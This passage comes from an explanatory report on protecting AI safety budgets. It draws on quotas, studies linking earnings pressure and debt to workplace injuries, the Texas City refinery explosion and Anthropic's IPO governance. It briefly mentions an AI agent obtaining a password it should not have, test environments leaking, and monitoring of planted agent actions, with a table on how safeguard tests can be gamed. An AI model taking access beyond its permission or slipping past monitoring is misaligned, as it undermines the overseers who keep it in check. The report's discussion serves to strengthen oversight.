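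Unlike a fixed percentage, the resource clause can adapt to a growing danger. But the word "appropriate" gives a safety team little help in an argument with a product manager. Larkfield could make the word more useful by recording which requests it refused, what they would have cost, and why it considered the remaining resources sufficient.

### Relabelling and waste

The most common objection to a safety quota is that companies can meet it by renaming work. Larkfield could immediately raise its safety share of R&D computing from 3 to 8 percent by counting its whole instruction-following project as safety, without spending anything or making any customer safer.

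The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code of any work they count towards the minimum. A company that used the required computing to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would not have to decide whether each project was really safety research, which is often impossible.

Having to publish may discourage researchers from testing their ideas on the company's newest models if the results would reveal how the models work. The group would therefore allow some redactions, with auditors making sure that companies still publish anything that improves capability. It also considers having auditors inspect unpublished work instead and estimate how much the company gains from it commercially. This second method may be more practical for a company's own budget, since Larkfield's managers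 can already see the code.

Some research honestly labelled as safety also makes models more capable, which can weaken a quota even when everyone follows it. In Gan's study of where safety computing should come from, a government loses little by fixing the shares before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also speeds up capability. Starting with a low minimum limits the harm from this overlap. The AI Futures Project suggests 5 percent partly because little would go wrong even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability.

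A quota can also force a company to spend money badly. A quarter of Larkfield's 140 million dollars of computing would be 35 million, 13 times what its twelve safety staff use now. The staff could not design enough useful experiments to use it all, and would probably run bigger versions of their current ones. Larkfield could hire more researchers, but not quickly. The AI Futures Project's proposal would let companies give the computing to outside safety organisations instead, which helps only if those organisations have people ready to use it.

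Both problems are worst when the quota is higher than the cost of the good projects available. Larkfield could therefore set a minimum of 5 percent of its spending, or 10 million dollars, which is less than the 14.8 million needed for its existing work and the four new requests. Nobody would have to invent or rename projects to reach the minimum, and anyone requesting money above it would still have to show what the project was worth.

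## Keeping the money in place and judging whether it worked

A safety budget can shrink after managers approve it. Suppose Larkfield funds the larger monitoring pilot, which costs 2 million dollars a year. In September the company expects the quarter's profit to fall 0.5 million short of what it promised investors, and pausing the pilot for three months would close the gap. The pilot's expected benefit is 11.8 million dollars a year, so the pause would save 0.5 million but give up about 3 million in expected benefit. However, the pilot has a 97.5 percent chance of preventing nothing in those three months. In that case, the pause will seem to have done no harm, and the manager who ordered it will have met the profit target.

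### Profit forecasts and injuries

Publicly traded companies can face this choice every quarter. Analysts forecast their profit per share as a single number, which managers treat as a target, and investors may react badly to even a small miss. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), eBay's share price fell 22 percent when its quarterly profit per share came in one cent below the forecast.

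Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied what happens to workers when a company tries to meet an earnings forecast. They matched injury records from American workplaces for 2002 to 2011 with their parent companies' profits. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They focused on companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found that such companies more often adjust their spending or accounts to reach the target.

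In the median workplace of companies that just reached the forecast, 4.24 of every 100 employees had a recorded injury in a year, compared with 3.69 at the other companies. Caskey and Ozel put the difference in injury rates at roughly 12 percent in their summary on the blog. Among the companies that just reached the forecast, injury rates were higher where discretionary spending (costs managers can easily change, such as training) had fallen unusually far, and also where each employee produced more.

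The pattern is consistent with managers cutting back on safety to meet profit forecasts, but it doesn't prove that they did. Companies weren't randomly assigned to just meet their forecasts, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, a sudden rush of orders could both lift profit to the target and tire the workforce. Companies also don't publish their safety spending, so Caskey and Ozel had to infer it from broader costs.

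The study's best evidence on cause is that the link was weaker where injuries cost the company more: in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance, in heavily unionised industries, and in companies that depended on government contracts.

Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates and discuss safety more when they present their results. This could be true even if pressure to meet analysts' forecasts harms safety, because attention from analysts is different from pressure to meet their forecasts.

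### Debt and injuries

Debt can also reduce a safety budget, since interest payments leave less money for everything else. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, followed American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year were about 5.6 percent higher. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the borrowing.

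Cohn and Wardlaw then used three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons that had little to do with safety:

| Event | Companies it affected | Change in their cash |
|---|---|---|
| A tax holiday in 2004 | Those with profits held abroad, which they could now bring home cheaply | Up |
| Swings in the oil price | Those that produced oil but also had other businesses | Up or down |
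| The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those with a lot of debt to repay just as lending dried up | Down |

The results were broadly similar in all three tests. Companies had fewer injuries when they had more cash and more injuries when they had less, especially if they already had a lot of debt. The oil price test covered only workplaces outside the oil business. Overall, a one standard deviation increase in cash flow is estimated to lower a company's injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 percent.

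This is better evidence of cause than the profit study, because one hidden factor would have to distort three unrelated events in the same direction. It still has weaknesses. *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), an earlier draft, included only 16 companies with oil businesses. An older, smaller study by other researchers found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though a company can cut safety without breaking a rule.

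Debt is evidently only one of several pressures on safety. UCLA Anderson Review cites research in which safety improved during the two years after private equity buyouts, even though buyouts usually add debt, which on the evidence above should make work more dangerous. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and the new owners wanted a clean safety record when they sold.

Both studies count ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to analyse statistically. They can't show whether the same pressures make a rare disaster more likely.

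### Texas City

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, traced budget cuts at the refinery back more than a decade, to when Amoco owned it.

| Period | What happened to the money |
|---|---|
| 1992 to 2000 | Capital spending fell by 84 percent |
| 1999 | After its merger with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent. Texas City cut capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45 percent in a year |
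| August 2002 | An internal study recommended 235 million dollars more for maintenance |
| October 2002 | BP's head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode" and refineries curbed their spending |
| 2004 | Texas City adopted a goal of lowering maintenance spending by 25 percent |
| Late 2004 | BP's refining executives set a 25 percent budget reduction "challenge" for 2005, as EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports |

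Anchors played a part. In 2003 BP's own auditors found a "checkbook mentality" at the site, in which managers spent the money they had instead of asking for what the risks required. The 2004 goal came from a comparison with similar refineries, which spent less on maintenance. After years of neglect, Texas City probably needed to spend more than those refineries did.

The bonus scheme gave cost categories a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent. Its only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which includes slips and falls but is a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. In July 2004 managers reported the site's best injury rate ever, yet the yearly number of leaks and similar releases had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

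Maintenance spending rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but this was also misleading because much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

The report connects poor maintenance to the explosion quite directly. Managers knew before the fatal start-up that three pieces of equipment needed for safe operation were faulty, and did not have them repaired. It is harder to establish that the budget was the reason. The investigators judged the cuts knowing that an explosion had followed, and a single refinery gave them no comparison with one that kept its budget. BP disputed that the cuts had harmed safety, and EHS Today's *CSB* notes that the company's own inquiry did not list budget decisions among the root causes.

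The head of another BP refinery considered the 25 percent cut of 1999 unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, which suggests that managers had some choice.

### Why a quiet year misleads

A company with a 5 percent yearly risk of a serious accident has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one. If it cuts safety spending and the risk doubles to 10 percent, the chance is still 35 percent.

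Suppose a manager initially thinks the cut is as likely to have done no harm as to have doubled the risk. The manager learns almost nothing from one year without an accident, because the probability that the cut did no harm rises only from 50 to 51 percent. After ten such years, it is still only 63 percent.

People tend to conclude much more than that from a quiet spell. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in experiments that people who learn the odds from experience give rare events too little weight, while people who read the same odds do not. Part of the reason is that many people who rely on experience never encounter the rare event. After three years at a company with a 5 percent yearly risk of a serious accident, 86 percent of managers would have seen none. Larkfield should therefore show its managers written probabilities and other companies' incidents instead of relying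 on their memory.

Near misses could help show whether the risk has changed, since they happen more often than serious incidents. Suppose Larkfield records 100 near misses for every serious incident. At a yearly risk of 5 percent it would expect five near misses a year, and at 10 percent it would expect ten. If the risk were still 5 percent, there would be only a 3 percent chance of ten or more in a year, so a count that high would be a real warning that the risk had risen. This works only if the ratio is fairly stable and people keep reporting near misses.

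They also have to read the reports correctly. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often treat a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened. If an agent obtains a password it should not have but never uses it, a team may feel that its safeguards work. The team would learn more by asking whether a safeguard stopped the agent or the company was lucky.

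Repenning and Sterman explain how a company can get into this state without anyone deciding to be careless. When output falls short, managers can press people to work harder or give them time to improve the system. Harder work raises output immediately, while time spent on improvement lowers it at first and raises it later. People under pressure therefore skip maintenance and training, and for a while the results look good. As the equipment deteriorates, output falls again and the pressure increases.

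The same could happen to test environments in an AI company. Suppose Larkfield's engineers spend a tenth of their time checking that these environments are sealed. If they stop, features arrive about a tenth faster that month, but the first leak may be a year away. The engineers who work through the weekend to contain it will be thanked, whereas nobody thanked the people who used to do the checks.

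### Developers with public shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They were sold at 83 dollars and closed that day at 97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company's adjusted operating income for the first half of the year was 1.6 billion dollars. Cutting safety spending by 100 million dollars would have raised that figure by about 6 percent, enough to meet a forecast it would otherwise have missed.

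Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes some protection against this. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its board must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

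A duty to balance interests doesn't set how much an organisation must spend on each of them. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft filing in which Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", said the returns on them were unclear, and said it must divide limited funds among computing, staff and safety. The draft gave no figure for spending on safety research, which investors would need to notice a cut and object to it.

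The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice. They get votes, but never enough to outvote the founders. This could be an advantage for safety spending, because impatient investors can't replace the management.

In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the law professor Roberto Tallarita points to a different weakness, which is that founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the Trust in a dispute over, say, two more months of testing. NPR explains that dissolving the Trust requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. Employees hold an estimated 232 billion dollars in shares, so many of them would lose a lot of money if the share price fell.

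Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates how much the company would pay for safety. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not a safety body, and he concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own. That counts against his conclusion, though a six-week delay by a company that had just raised over 100 billion dollars is fairly weak evidence. The same decision after two disappointing quarters would be much stronger.

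Debt is probably a smaller worry for now, since Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at 131 billion dollars. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly 800 billion. If sales slow, the company will still owe those payments, and it can cut safety staff more easily than it can get out of a signed contract.

Insurance may not restrain AI developers the way workers' compensation restrains other employers. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Customers might do more to restrain developers. Rice Business' *Safety Isn’t a Sunk Cost* describes an experiment in which 312 managers chose among imaginary suppliers of oilfield equipment. Safety training accounted for about a fifth of their decision, but the experiment doesn't show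 whether they would pay for it with real money.

### The review

Larkfield can't prevent every bad cut, but it can make the effects visible sooner. The review begins before the money goes out, when staff write down their forecasts as ranges and set a date for checking each one. For example, they might forecast what the evaluation will cost, when the incident team will be complete, and how many planted actions the monitoring software will catch.

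Someone later scores these forecasts. For a range that should contain the result 80 percent of the time, a standard rule is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

A lower score is better. Suppose the safety staff forecast that an evaluation will cost between 1.8 and 2.2 million dollars, and the finance staff forecast between 1.6 and 2.8 million. If it costs 2.5 million, the safety staff score 3.4, which is the width of their range (0.4) plus 10 times the amount by which the cost exceeded it (0.3). The finance staff score 1.2, the width of their range. If it costs 2 million, the safety staff score 0.4 and the finance staff still score 1.2. The rule penalises both false precision and ranges too wide to be useful.

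Checking forecasts against outcomes can't establish the probability of a disaster, because a forecast of zero looks right in most years. The company has to judge its forecasters on questions that are answered within months, and be cautious about their estimates of rare events.

During the year, Larkfield would count near misses and finished repairs, and test its safeguards. A test is especially useful after a cut. Suppose the monitoring team loses half its reviewers, and the share of planted actions it catches drops from 80 to 60 percent. That drop is very unlikely to be chance if each test used 100 planted actions, but it could easily be chance if each used only ten.

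If outcomes are frequent enough, a comparison group is even better. Rice Business cites a study of a New York City law that required construction workers to take 40 hours of safety training. Injury rates fell by about 16 to 19 percent relative to those at comparable employers. Larkfield could introduce its monitoring on a random half of its traffic first and compare the damage agents do in each half.

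Cuts to the safety budget during the year should need approval from someone whose pay doesn't depend on product sales, such as an independent director. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) made a similar recommendation when it urged regulators to make companies assess how budget cuts affect safety. Anthropic's Trust does not run daily operations (The Korea Times, *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records*, 2026), so it would not fill this role.

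Directors also risk much less by using a power to refuse a single budget cut than by dismissing a chief executive. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that OpenAI's safety-minded directors damaged their own cause when they removed Sam Altman, because he returned and they lost their seats.

An approver who gets blamed for accidents but never for waste will block every cut. Larkfield should therefore let safety managers move money freely from a safeguard that fails its tests to one that passes, and end a safeguard when the danger it addresses has gone, but not just because a year has passed without incidents.

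People will adapt to whatever the review measures:

| Measure | How someone could game it | Partial defence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for forecast ranges | Forecast only easy things, or delay a bill so that the cost lands inside the range | Finance staff choose the questions and count unpaid bills |
| Near misses | Stop reporting them, or report trivial ones to look vigilant | Compare the reports with a random sample of logs |
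| Completed repairs | Do the easy ones first, or mark unfinished work as done | Rank repairs by danger and recheck some |
| Tests of safeguards | Adjust the software to catch the planted actions and little else | Have another team write new ones each time |
| Approval of cuts | Leave posts empty or lend staff to the product team, so that no cut appears | Require approval for lost staff time and computing as well as money |

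Bonuses make it harder to judge whether safety spending worked. At Texas City, the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The manager responsible said it had fallen since BP dropped the measure from the bonus formula in 2003. That is a reason to include such measures in bonus formulas, but bonuses also give people a reason to tick off work they haven't done. After a fire in 2004, BP's own investigators warned that the incentives at the site might encourage people to hide mistakes.

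Paying people to find problems may be safer than paying them for having none, because a false report can be checked, while a hidden near miss leaves no record. Rice Business describes a Pennsylvania nursing home chain that trained staff to spot early bedsores and offered up to 200 dollars to whichever shift caught the most. The share of residents with bedsores fell from 23 to 9 percent. This is one success story without a comparison group, and a shift could have reported doubtful cases to win.

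### Signs of a budget in trouble

The approved total can stay the same while the work behind it disappears. Larkfield could look for these signs every quarter:

| Sign | What may be going wrong | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved posts stay empty | Managers are saving the salaries | Few people have the skills | Whether anyone has advertised the posts and made offers |
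| Tests keep moving to a later date | The release schedule comes first | The model isn't ready to test | Whether the release date moved too |
| Computing goes unused | Product jobs take priority on the chips | An experiment failed early | How long safety jobs waited |
| Repairs pass their deadlines | Engineers are doing other work | A repair proved harder than expected | The age of the most dangerous ones |
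| Emergency spending rises | Routine maintenance has stopped | A new product has early faults | The split between planned and urgent work |

Suppose Larkfield's safety team has a computing budget of 2.7 million dollars for the year and has used only 0.8 million by the end of June, when an even pace would have used 1.35 million. If its jobs spent weeks waiting behind product jobs, the company has in effect cut the budget without deciding to. If the team had no experiments ready to run, more computing would not help, and it may have too few researchers.

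Managers can hide these signs too. They can fill a post on paper with someone who still works on the product, run a shortened test on the original date, or use up the computing in December on experiments nobody needs. So Larkfield should look at the results as well as the spending. A team that has used all its computing should be able to name a question it answered, and an incident team with no vacancies should be able to stop a running model in an unannounced test.
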